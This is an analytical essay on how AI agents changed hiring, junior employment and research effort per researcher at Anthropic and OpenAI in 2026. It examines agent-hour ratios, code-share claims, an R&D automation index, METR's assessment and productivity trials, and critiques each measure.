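The Anthropic Institute published *How Employment Is Changing at Anthropic* on 16 October 2026. Two of its four authors, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, are economists at Anthropic. The other two are Nathan Wilmers, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Regina Catipon, a data scientist at the software company Atlassian. The paper combines personnel and hiring records with data on AI use and output, staff surveys, calendars, internal messages and interviews with 17 employees.

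The finding that attracted the most attention was that juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's new technical hires between early 2025 and mid-2026, and from 21 to 14 percent of all its technical employees. Some coverage misreported these falling shares as falling numbers. The title of Infobae's *Anthropic dejó de contratar juniors* (2026) translates as "Anthropic stopped hiring juniors", which is false if juniors make up 9 percent of a growing number of technical hires. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* infers that hiring as a whole seems to have dropped, but the sentence it quotes from the study is about hiring per dollar of revenue, which has been lower at Anthropic than at earlier large technology companies. Revenue grew about thirteenfold and staff roughly threefold, so hiring per dollar can be low even when hiring is very fast.

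The number of junior technical employees probably rose, even though their share of technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. If technical staff grew by a factor of about 2.75 in the last year alone, the company has about 1.8 times as many juniors as before. Juniors' share of new hires fell to a third of its earlier level, so the company now hires fewer of them each month unless its technical hiring has more than tripled. Promotions also lower the share of juniors on the staff, since someone hired as a junior in early 2025 may no longer count as one in mid-2026. Promotions don't affect the share among new hires, so it is better evidence of a change in recruitment.

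Job postings changed first. According to Infobae, junior openings have dropped sharply since December 2025 and now make up 6 percent of technical openings. Juniors make up a larger share of hires, at 9 percent, perhaps because hires lag behind advertisements by some months. Discussions about needing fewer juniors began in January 2026, in the teams that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, most heavily. One interviewee recalled that a jump in the models' abilities changed overnight what the team was looking for. By April, engineering and research teams had made entry-level technical posts a lower priority.

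In a survey that month, around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers reported hiring less because of AI, according to the study as quoted in People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%*. The managers were comparing their hiring with what they would otherwise have done, so this doesn't conflict with technical staff more than doubling. The larger share among machine-learning managers is notable because their teams are presumably closer to research than the average engineering team.

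In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained the preference for experienced staff by saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. This resembles Fourie's model of a laboratory, in which a leader with scarce judgement hands team members' tasks to AI. It also fits Gans and Goldfarb's argument that automating one task raises the value of the tasks that remain. Neither theory predicts whether the lab ends up with more people or fewer, and Anthropic's fast-growing revenue would have paid for more staff in any case.

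Interviewers' written assessments of candidates changed in the same direction. For technical roles, mentions of autonomy and judgement have increased the most since 2024, while mentions of expertise in a specific field have fallen the most. Interviewers noted a candidate's record with AI tools in about 5 percent of technical assessments in 2024 and three times as often in 2026. For non-technical roles, the rate quadrupled from 7 percent. One manager expected models to remain good at some things and bad at others, so wanted people who could move between fields. If many managers hired this way, headcount by specialism would become less informative.

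Anthropic employees who had been there for at least a year were also 50 percent more likely to change department in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. In the spring of 2026, a team that wrote short texts for Claude's interface, such as greetings, set up agents to write them. The team then moved on to writing prompts and evaluations for Claude, and the evaluation work is arguably research support. The move may therefore have increased research labour without changing the company's headcount. Anthropic says it prefers to reassign people rather than dismiss them when AI takes over their role, so layoffs would be a poor sign of automation there.

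### Agent hours and the people the agents wait for

The study compares the hours that agents and people work. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that the study defines agent hours as the running time of agents and subagents, which are helpers that another agent starts. This includes the time a model spends computing its answers and actively using tools, but excludes waits of more than 30 minutes. For people, the study assumes a 40-hour week.

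The ratio depends on how hours are counted. If one agent starts ten subagents that run in parallel for an hour, the subagents alone add ten agent hours. If employees work 60 hours a week rather than 40, a ratio of six to one becomes four to one. The 30-minute rule also seems to count some shorter waits as working time. The figures are still useful for following a trend within the company as long as the definition stays the same, but using more subagents would raise the ratio even if the agents achieved no more.

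Press accounts confused two different totals. In March 2026, autonomous and interactive agents combined passed human working hours for the first time, according to the study quoted in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Interactive agents work in sessions that an employee directs, and autonomous ones run without someone in the session. By August, interactive agents alone were working six times as many hours as the people directing them. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the six-to-one ratio as covering all agents and all staff, which is broader than the quoted wording. The August figure leaves out autonomous agents and may also leave out employees who use no agents, so the two figures don't show a single ratio growing from one to six in five months. According to the quoted sentence, the combined total passed human hours in March, so a date of May could be right only for some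 narrower total.

In Anthropic's research organisations, the ratio of agent to human work in August was 19 to one, according to Financial Express. The earlier table of elasticities also uses 19, but it assumes that an agent workday is worth as much as a human one, which Anthropic's agent hours don't establish. OpenAI's research teams reported 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in mid-August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Differences in how the two companies count agent work may explain as much of the gap as differences in how they work.

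In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time waiting for a person. They can still work more hours than their users because people keep many sessions open. If each session ran a single agent for a fifth of the time, 240 agent hours (six times a 40-hour week) would take 1,200 hours of open sessions, or about seven sessions open day and night. Fewer sessions would be needed if they used subagents.

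Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention limits what the agents produce. If so, people and agents are complements at Anthropic, at least in interactive work, and another employee would let the company make more use of its agents. Research effort would then still respond strongly to headcount, even though headcount no longer measures its level. But the waiting time is fairly weak evidence for this. Leaving a session open is easy, so employees may open many and return to them when convenient. In that case, the 80 percent figure would be high even if another employee added little. The figure also covers only interactive sessions, and a lab could avoid the limit by making more of its agents autonomous.

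The volume of AI output is better evidence that attention is scarce. Financial Express reports that reading everything from interactive sessions would take 424 hours a week in engineering and research, 43 in finance and accounting, and 35 in sales. If these are hours per employee, as the comparison with a working week in other accounts suggests, a researcher who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of it, so researchers evidently leave most of it unread. How much this matters depends on the material, since a person may need to read only the last line of a long log but may have to check every step of a subtle analysis.

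People also spend more of their time managing. The share of interactive sessions devoted to what the study calls meta-work, such as setting up, monitoring and coordinating agents, rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. The median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff without management duties spent 16 percent more. Some of the increase in meetings came from the company's growth rather than from agents. An hour of a researcher's time therefore went to a different mix of work in 2026 than in 2025, a change that headcount doesn't measure.

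### Code per engineer and the comparison of adopters

Output per employee rose in every department for which the study gives a figure. The increase in code was by far the largest:

| Measure | Growth factor |
|---|---|
| Code commits per engineer | 5.1 |
| Data queries per data scientist | 3.1 |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1 |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7 |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 |
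| Invoices processed per accounts-payable employee | 1.4 |

A commit is a recorded change to a body of code, and it can be one line or a thousand. The factor of 5.1 for commits covers December 2025 to May 2026. Treating it as the growth in effort per engineer assumes that the average commit still represented as much useful work as before. Managers' commits also doubled, according to Business Today. Deals and hires are closer to what the company ultimately wants, and they rose much less than commits, although they also involve work that agents are worse at. Mint reports from the prospectus that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but few people would claim that useful work per engineer grew that much.

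To better estimate the causal effect of coding agents on output, Wilmers and colleagues followed 192 engineers who adopted them and 74 who did not during the period. This kind of comparison uses the change in the second group's output to estimate how the adopters' output would have changed without agents, and attributes the rest of the adopters' change to the agents. It removes fixed differences between the groups, such as some engineers always writing more code than others. The adopters' output rose sharply after they started using agents.

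The comparison can't remove differences that arise at the moment of adoption. An engineer about to start a large project has a good reason to try a coding agent, and would have written more code anyway. The study acknowledges that adoption was not random and that people with more ambitious projects may have had a stronger motive to adopt. The 74 non-adopters are also an unusual group, since one employee told the researchers that there is pressure at the company to use Claude for everything. They may have had work that agents did badly. And if they had to review the extra code their colleagues produced, they would have written less themselves, which would make the benefit of agents look larger than it was.

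The extra code could also be of poor quality. Wilmers and colleagues checked how often AI-written and human-written code was later deleted, removed because of a bug, or reversed, and found no significant difference. This is evidence that the extra code wasn't mostly bad, but weaker evidence that it was worth writing, because useless code that nobody touches would pass all three checks. The researchers acknowledge that these indicators miss some aspects of quality and that more code need not mean greater business impact.

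Employees' own accounts were more modest than the code figures. Infobae reports that in an April 2026 staff survey, 27 percent said Claude had made them more productive, and another 20 percent said their work had changed from doing tasks to managing Claudes. These seem to be separate categories, so the 27 percent may not include everyone who felt more productive. Still, the figure fits poorly with the idea that effort per person had risen fivefold across the company.

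### The share sale and other explanations

Anthropic published all this just before asking investors for money. It filed the prospectus on 26 October 2026, and the sale raised $81 billion, according to Down To Earth's *The AI sword is falling on young job seekers*. The magazine argues that AI executives softened their warnings about job losses as share sales approached, because investors prefer to hear that AI multiplies productivity. It doesn't single out this study, but the study's message also suits a share sale, because it describes a company that sells AI agents, uses them more than almost anyone and gets several times more output from each employee. Mint reads the productivity figures in the prospectus as part of the same pitch to investors.

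This is a reason to distrust the choice of measures more than the personnel records. Commits and agent hours are figures a company would pick if it wanted to look transformed. The junior share of hires is a simpler count and awkward to publicise, as the headlines about it showed. The authors also volunteered the caveats about quality and self-selection, and warned that other companies couldn't copy many of Anthropic's practices.

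The fall in junior hiring could also have had causes that don't depend on Claude doing any work. A company that has become famous and rich can recruit experienced people who would have turned it down two years earlier. One that triples its staff in a year may want recruits who need little training, because it has few people free to train them. Entry-level technology jobs were also scarce elsewhere, for reasons that economists still dispute.

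There are two pieces of evidence that AI contributed. Managers gave it as a reason, although people sometimes misjudge why they hire, and staff at an AI company may find this explanation especially natural. The stronger evidence is that junior posts fell most in the roles where employees used Claude for its most complex tasks. Fame, money and a lack of trainers would have affected most technical roles, so they don't easily explain that pattern. They could explain it if experienced applicants were most plentiful in those same roles, as might be true of software engineering. Agents probably reduced the demand for juniors at Anthropic, but the study can't show by how much.

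### What an outsider would have inferred

An accurate count of Anthropic's total staff would have been a good guide to the growth of its technical staff in 2026. Total staff grew by a factor of 3 and technical staff by about 2.75, so the total would have overstated the growth factor by 9 percent. The distortion from sales staff, a common complaint about total headcount, was therefore minor at this lab in this year. Using the press figure of 3,500 employees instead of about 5,300 would have caused a larger error.

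An analyst who recorded the experience required in each job posting could have noticed that entry-level technical jobs began disappearing in December 2025, about three months before agent hours overtook human hours. Since technical hiring was still growing, this would have ruled out a simple hiring freeze. It would have suggested a change in how the work was done, but it could equally have meant that the company was richer and choosier. Agents' contribution also can't be estimated from the fall in the junior share of openings to 6 percent, because the same fall could occur whether agents replaced a few routine tasks or most of them.

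The analyst would have had no evidence of the agent hours, the code that sales staff now produce or the copywriters who moved to evaluating models. Of these, the agent hours matter most for research effort. At 19 agent hours per human hour, agents contribute as much as researchers if an agent hour is worth only about a twentieth of a researcher's hour. Research effort therefore probably grew at least as much as technical staff, unless the added coordination and competition for computing resources offset what the new people contributed.

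Headcount is less reliable for comparing companies. Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning found that start-ups built around AI have about 25 percent fewer employees than comparable firms, according to Diario TI, which cautions that the study doesn't show that AI is the only cause. If firms differ that much in how many people they need, a moderate gap in headcount between two labs may not reflect a difference in research effort. If OpenAI reached its planned 8,000 employees, it would have about 1.5 times Anthropic's headcount as estimated from the prospectus. Anthropic would match OpenAI's total effort if its effort per employee were 1.5 times as high, but staff totals and job postings wouldn't show whether it was.

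## The labs' own measurements of how much work AI does

Staff and hiring records cover only headcount, one of the two factors in research effort. The other, effort per researcher, depends on how much useful work agents do, and the labs hold the logs that would help estimate it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures from those logs. The share of code that AI writes is the easiest to count, but it is an indirect measure of research. The share of research in which AI takes the lead is a more direct measure, but it is much harder to determine.

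### The share of code that AI writes

In October 2024, Google said AI generated over 25 percent of its new code, and it later reported 50 and then 75 percent. These figures cover the whole company, including search, advertising and cloud services, so they are a poor guide to the share at Google DeepMind.

Anthropic, which mostly builds AI, attributes to Claude more than 80 percent of the lines it merged into its production code in May 2026. The figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The share was in the low single digits before the company previewed Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80 percent figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and because the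 lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include some that ordinary software generated. The broader definition may be better for measuring research, because researchers throw away much of their experimental code after a run and a count of merged lines leaves it out.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the claim, arguing in 2025 that AI wasn't yet writing 90 percent of the company's code. Its author also guessed that even if AI did write 90 percent, engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI lets people easily produce a lot of code that is worth very little.

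AI can write a high share of the code without saving anyone time. If engineers write as much as they always did and agents add four lines for each of theirs, the AI share is 80 percent. Anthropic's figures are close to this. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. If Claude wrote 80 percent of the new total, the rest was 1.6 times the old amount, and if Claude wrote 90 percent, the rest was 0.8 times the old amount. So the number of lines that Anthropic doesn't credit to Claude seems to have stayed roughly level, with Claude's lines added on top.

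Anthropic calls the factor of eight "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A discussion of a personal note by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives a way to gauge how large the overstatement could be. If each piece of useful work needs a fixed amount of code and coding once took half of an engineer's time, then by Amdahl's law even instantaneous coding could only double the engineer's useful work, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold increase in code would mean either that coding used to take at least seven eighths of the time or that engineers now produce more code for each piece of useful work. The second explanation is more plausible. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup that nobody would otherwise have done, and such work was presumably worth less than what people did first.

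Anthropic's prospectus puts code per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 at 45 times the 2024 level, which makes the measure look even worse. The earlier figure of 8 times was for the typical engineer and this one is for the average, which may explain what would otherwise be a strange jump in one quarter. A few people running very large numbers of agents can raise the average a lot without changing the typical case.

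### What researchers estimate for themselves

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in internal use, as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. An analyst who starts from headcount needs almost exactly this number. Limiting the question to those projects also excludes the extra work that people do only because AI makes it easy, which inflates counts of code.

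The answers are guesses. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases. Later informal polls on the company's Slack gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model in October 2026 put themselves at around 12 times their productivity without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which saw the results while assessing the company, treated them as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

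Multiplying the median of researchers' personal estimates of their gains from AI by the number of researchers would overstate the lab's total effort. One researcher who works four times as fast can take more of the computing cluster and more of the reviewers' time, but if everyone works four times as fast, they compete for both. Anthropic has already found that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. The median is therefore closer to the value of AI to one researcher while everyone else's demands stay the same.

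### Choosing the next research step

On most accounts, research taste is the part of the job that keeps effort tied to headcount. Favaro and Clark include a test of one small part of it. Anthropic reviewed Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

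Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. The rise of 13 points is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It is about twice its standard error, based on 129 cases and treating the two results as independent samples.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so a score above 50 percent here doesn't mean the model has better judgement than the researcher. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models' proposals won only about 20 percent of the time. If the researcher went wrong in one decision in ten and made a strong move in the rest, a model that won 64 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second would beat the researcher about 24 percent of the time overall.

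The second set of moments also shows that the judge didn't always prefer Claude's proposals. The judge could still have a subtler bias, for example if newer models phrase their proposals in a way it likes. A model that is better a quarter of the time is already a useful adviser to someone who can recognise a better idea. That would raise effort per researcher, but the researcher would still be necessary.

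### Agent time and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers the company's research organisation and is the more detailed account of researchers' day-to-day use of agents. The median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile over $7,000, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At 250 working days a year, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year respectively.

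These two figures imply that spending is very uneven. If the top tenth spent only $7,000 a day each and the next four tenths only $600 each, the average over the whole organisation would still be at least $940, well above the median. A typical researcher at OpenAI therefore has much less agent time than the average suggests, and the lab could lose more effort when one heavy user leaves than when several light users do. Spending is also an uncertain guide to the value of the work. A customer who pays $7,000 a day presumably expects at least that much value, but OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their own tokens, and the models probably cost the company less to run than it charges for them.

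Total agent running time was below total human working time until June. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions against treating this as three extra researchers for each one on staff. The ratio reported for November was 5.7, which is 84 percent higher. The August figure also comes from an unusual period, since OpenAI had restricted some of its training after a security incident in July.

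The denominator is broad because OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. If agents worked almost entirely for 60 percent of these people, the ratio would be 5.2 for that group and close to zero for everyone else. Multiplying 3.1 by a headcount therefore requires the headcount of the entire research organisation. A list of paper authors, or of people with "research" in their job titles, may be a different group. The numerator is a little too small because OpenAI's figures for coding agents cover most but not all of their use.

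### Which research tasks the agents do

OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter were higher in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. Running an experiment is closer to research than writing a line of code, and the average excludes people who ran no experiments. But the company's computing power also grew a great deal over that period, as OpenAI points out, and researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without agents. A ten-minute test also counts the same as a week-long training run.

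To see what agents were working on, OpenAI sorted the tokens they produced (the units of text that models read and write) by research task, using a list from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, an American database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its entry for computer researchers is too vague to use here, with tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's list is more detailed, with over sixty tasks at a frontier lab in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them.

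In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated the agents' token output. By August, agents were producing more tokens in every phase, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. That fits the view that people still choose the direction. Token counts are a bad measure of influence, though, because a program takes thousands of tokens while advice to drop a line of research takes a dozen. Agents could have had a real effect on planning while producing very few planning tokens.

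OpenAI used a separate agent to classify whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, for both short and long tasks. But over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That figure doesn't measure how much human time the tasks took, because a task that needed 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and one that needed three hours would both count as a success with an intervention. If the tasks would each have taken a person six hours, a researcher could in principle finish 18 of them in the time one used to take if each needed 20 minutes of attention, but only two if each needed three hours.

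Anthropic's results for similar sessions look better. Claude succeeded without correction in 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier, with a Claude model again as the judge. The two companies' tasks and judges differ, so the results don't show that Anthropic's agents need less help. People at both companies also choose which tasks to give agents, so success rates can fall while agents improve if researchers hand over more ambitious tasks, and can rise if researchers learn to avoid what agents do badly.

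OpenAI's clearest sign that agents replaced some human work is that researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of its main internal support channels. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where requests rose to make up for the drop. Attendance also fell during 2026 at office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments. One team ended its sessions and spent the time improving other systems, which put those hours back into research support without changing headcount. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours this was, and troubleshooting is only one part of the job.

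### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic has tried to combine the whole range of tasks into one number. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026, introduced a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which uses the scale that Epoch AI had attached to its list of tasks:

| Level | Epoch AI's name for it | Who does the work |
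|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People do all of it |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, for example for looking something up |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves |
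| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

Claude was at level 4 for 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based its ratings on internal work records, including Slack.

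Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. This allows it to read far more records than people could, but a model may rate the work of another version of itself too highly. The records themselves may also favour the agents, since an agent leaves a transcript of each step, while a researcher can think through a problem without leaving any record. Epoch AI describes even its own human ratings as quite subjective. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether AI did "large chunks" of a piece of work under "close" direction or "most of the task" under supervision.

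Much of the rise since February could come from that threshold. If most tasks were just short of level 4 in February and about a quarter had moved slightly past it by August, the index would jump from near zero to 26 percent although the work had changed only a little. The average level across all tasks would have risen much less. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd that extends Anthropic's automation data to plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027. That is a large extrapolation from a share that can rise this quickly when the work changes only a little.

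A percentage of "research and development" also requires weights for how much each task counts. Mint's account and Raj's account in *AI is now building AI* give the percentage without the weights. Suppose Claude leads only the coding of experiments, which is 3 of 60 tasks but takes 26 percent of working hours. The index would be 26 percent if tasks were weighted by hours and 5 percent if they were weighted equally. If they were weighted by influence on the next model, nobody could say with confidence what the index would be.

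To estimate effort per researcher, it would be best to weight each task by the hours it took before agents arrived. Amdahl's law would then turn the index into a speed-up, given a guess at how much human time remains at each level. For example, 26 percent of the work might be at level 4, 64 percent at level 3 and 10 percent below that. If people still spend a tenth of the old time on level 4 work, half on level 3 work and all of it on the rest, the job takes 0.45 of the old time and researchers are 2.2 times as fast. If they spend 30 percent and 80 percent instead, the job takes 0.69 of the old time and the speed-up is only 1.4. Both cases are consistent with Anthropic's levels, because the levels describe who directs the work, not how much time people spend on it.

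Those weights can't be taken from current work, because agents change what a lab does. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raised this objection to any measure of the fraction of work that AI does. For example, if a lab has 100 tasks led by people and adds 35 led by Claude that nobody would have bothered with before, Claude leads 26 percent of the tasks, but the original 100 still take as many people as before.

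### From agent hours to research effort

Agent hours are the only one of these measures that both labs publish in a similar form, so it is tempting to convert them directly into effort. With a researcher's own work set to 1,

effort per researcher = 1 + q × r

where r is the number of agent hours for each human hour and q is the worth of an agent hour, as a fraction of the worth of a researcher's hour. An agent hour that does as much useful research as a researcher's hour has a q of 1, and one that produces nothing has a q of 0.

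| Lab and date | r | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Anthropic's research organisations, August 2026 | 19 | 2.9 | 10.5 | 20 |

Nobody has published a measurement of q. Working backwards from other estimates gives two values that differ by a factor of 11, even though both use the same count of hours. If Anthropic's researchers put in twice the effort they would without agents, q is 1/19, or about 0.05. If they put in 12 times as much, as the October polls suggest, q is 11/19, or about 0.58.

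*When AI builds itself* reports how long people and agents spent on the same problem in one project. Two researchers spent about a week on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the two researchers worked 80 hours between them, the agents took ten times as long and got much further, so an agent hour was worth more than a tenth of a human hour on that problem. But the problem suited agents unusually well, because people had chosen it and written scoring rules that let agents try many ideas and keep what scored best. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. For the rest of a lab's work, q could be much lower.

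In another of the report's examples, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Valuing the agent's time at four years of labour would set q too high, because Anthropic would never have assigned someone to the job for that long. The fixes are worth what the company would have been willing to give up for them.

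The formula rests on the generous assumptions that human and agent work are perfect substitutes and that researchers do as much of their own work as before. If researchers spend a share m of their time supervising agents, effort per researcher is 1 − m + q × r. With m at 0.2, q at 0.1 and OpenAI's August ratio for r, that is 1.1 rather than 1.3, so supervision would take up about two thirds of the gain.

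There's also no reason for q to stay constant as r grows. Researchers presumably give agents the most suitable work first, and agents may spend later hours on duplicated attempts. If q at OpenAI had fallen from 0.3 in August to 0.16 in November, the rise in r from 3.1 to 5.7 would have added nothing to effort. But q could also have risen, since better models raise it, and an outsider who sees only r can't tell which happened.

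Comparisons between the labs are even less reliable, because the two count agent hours differently. With a q of 0.1 at both, an Anthropic researcher would represent 2.2 times as much effort as an OpenAI researcher. If Anthropic's hours included more waiting and were worth 0.05 each, while OpenAI's were worth 0.5, the OpenAI researcher would represent more effort, by 2.6 to 2.0. Correcting a headcount ranking with the published hours could therefore make it worse.

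The number of agents is an even weaker measure. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. If all of them ran around the clock, they would have worked about 5 million hours a week. Based on estimates from its prospectus and workforce study, Anthropic had perhaps 3,000 technical employees, so the agents would have worked about 42 hours for every hour worked by a technical employee. This is over twice the ratio of 19 for the research organisations. The groups aren't the same, but the gap probably also means that many of the 30,000 agents were idle at any given moment, waiting for a person or another program.

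### Reasons to exaggerate, reasons to hold back

Like Anthropic's workforce study, these reports can serve as advertising for the coding agents that both companies sell. OpenAI repeats the ratio of 3.1 agent workdays as an example of what agents can do in a post about how customers spend more as they find more value. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its June report just as it was preparing to go public. OpenAI had also announced the year before that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* it declares that it has met this goal by its own measurements. Anthropic also has a political motive, since it argues for the option to slow AI development and the case is stronger if AI is about to build itself.

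Labs also have motives to understate or withhold their figures. High figures frighten the public, make regulation more likely, and may trigger a company's own commitments. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought the company had apparently already crossed it. Detailed figures also help competitors. A lab with mixed motives may not falsify anything, but it can choose which measures to publish. Neither company has published the ones that would settle the value of q, such as how long researchers spend on the same tasks with and without agents.

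Anthropic's use of staff surveys shows why the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Its February 2026 risk report cited a survey of model use. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how far AI could speed up research before automating it completely, which would be a reason to think the report understated AI's effect on research. A month later, Anthropic was publicising another staff poll, in which the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output.

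Outside checks have only begun. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. The main exception so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They mainly studied how fast models improve, which is a measure of output, so they didn't audit the automation index or the agent hours. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and that fully autonomous contributions were still the smaller part, which is consistent with the index's finding that Claude hasn't reached level 5 anywhere.

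METR also saw records of headcount, of which employees had contributed to progress, and of spending on agents over time, all of which are needed for a serious estimate of effort per researcher. The public can't use these records because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised the company's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations continuing access and have them monitor key metrics, including those in its September post.

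*Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's next disclosure, published in November 2026, proposes that developers compare how well their models predict text after the first stage of training. Labs could standardise this measure more easily than agent hours, but it measures the results of research, whatever mix of people, agents and chips produced them.

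## Experiments and field studies of output per researcher

Staff polls and agent logs do not establish how much more a person gets done with AI than without it. Researchers, mostly outside the frontier labs, have tried to measure this without relying on users' opinions. Most of their studies follow software developers, whose work overlaps with only part of AI research, but two teams have also had agents work on research questions.

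Some studies give more direct evidence of effort per researcher than others. If a developer finishes a task fixed in advance in half the usual time, each hour of the developer's work, including the agents' work, represents twice as much effort. Counts of code changes or product releases are weaker evidence, because people can change what they make as well as how fast they make it.

### METR's trial of early 2025

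*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they had listed the tasks before the random assignment, they couldn't make AI look better by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

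The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Experts in machine learning and economics had predicted savings of 38 and 39 percent. The developers thought they were working at 1.25 times their unaided speed when they were working at 0.84 times, so their estimate was too high by about half. An analyst who used that estimate to adjust a headcount would have raised the figure for effort when it should have been lowered.

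The slowdown result is now out of date, because it came from early tools. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, and they knew their code extremely well, which left AI less to add. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, and they warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. One participant wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that anyone still citing it three months later would be making a mistake. But the gap between the speed developers perceived and the speed the study measured is still a reason to doubt any staff poll about productivity.

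### Why METR had to change the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 and explained why it no longer trusted the method (METR, 2026).

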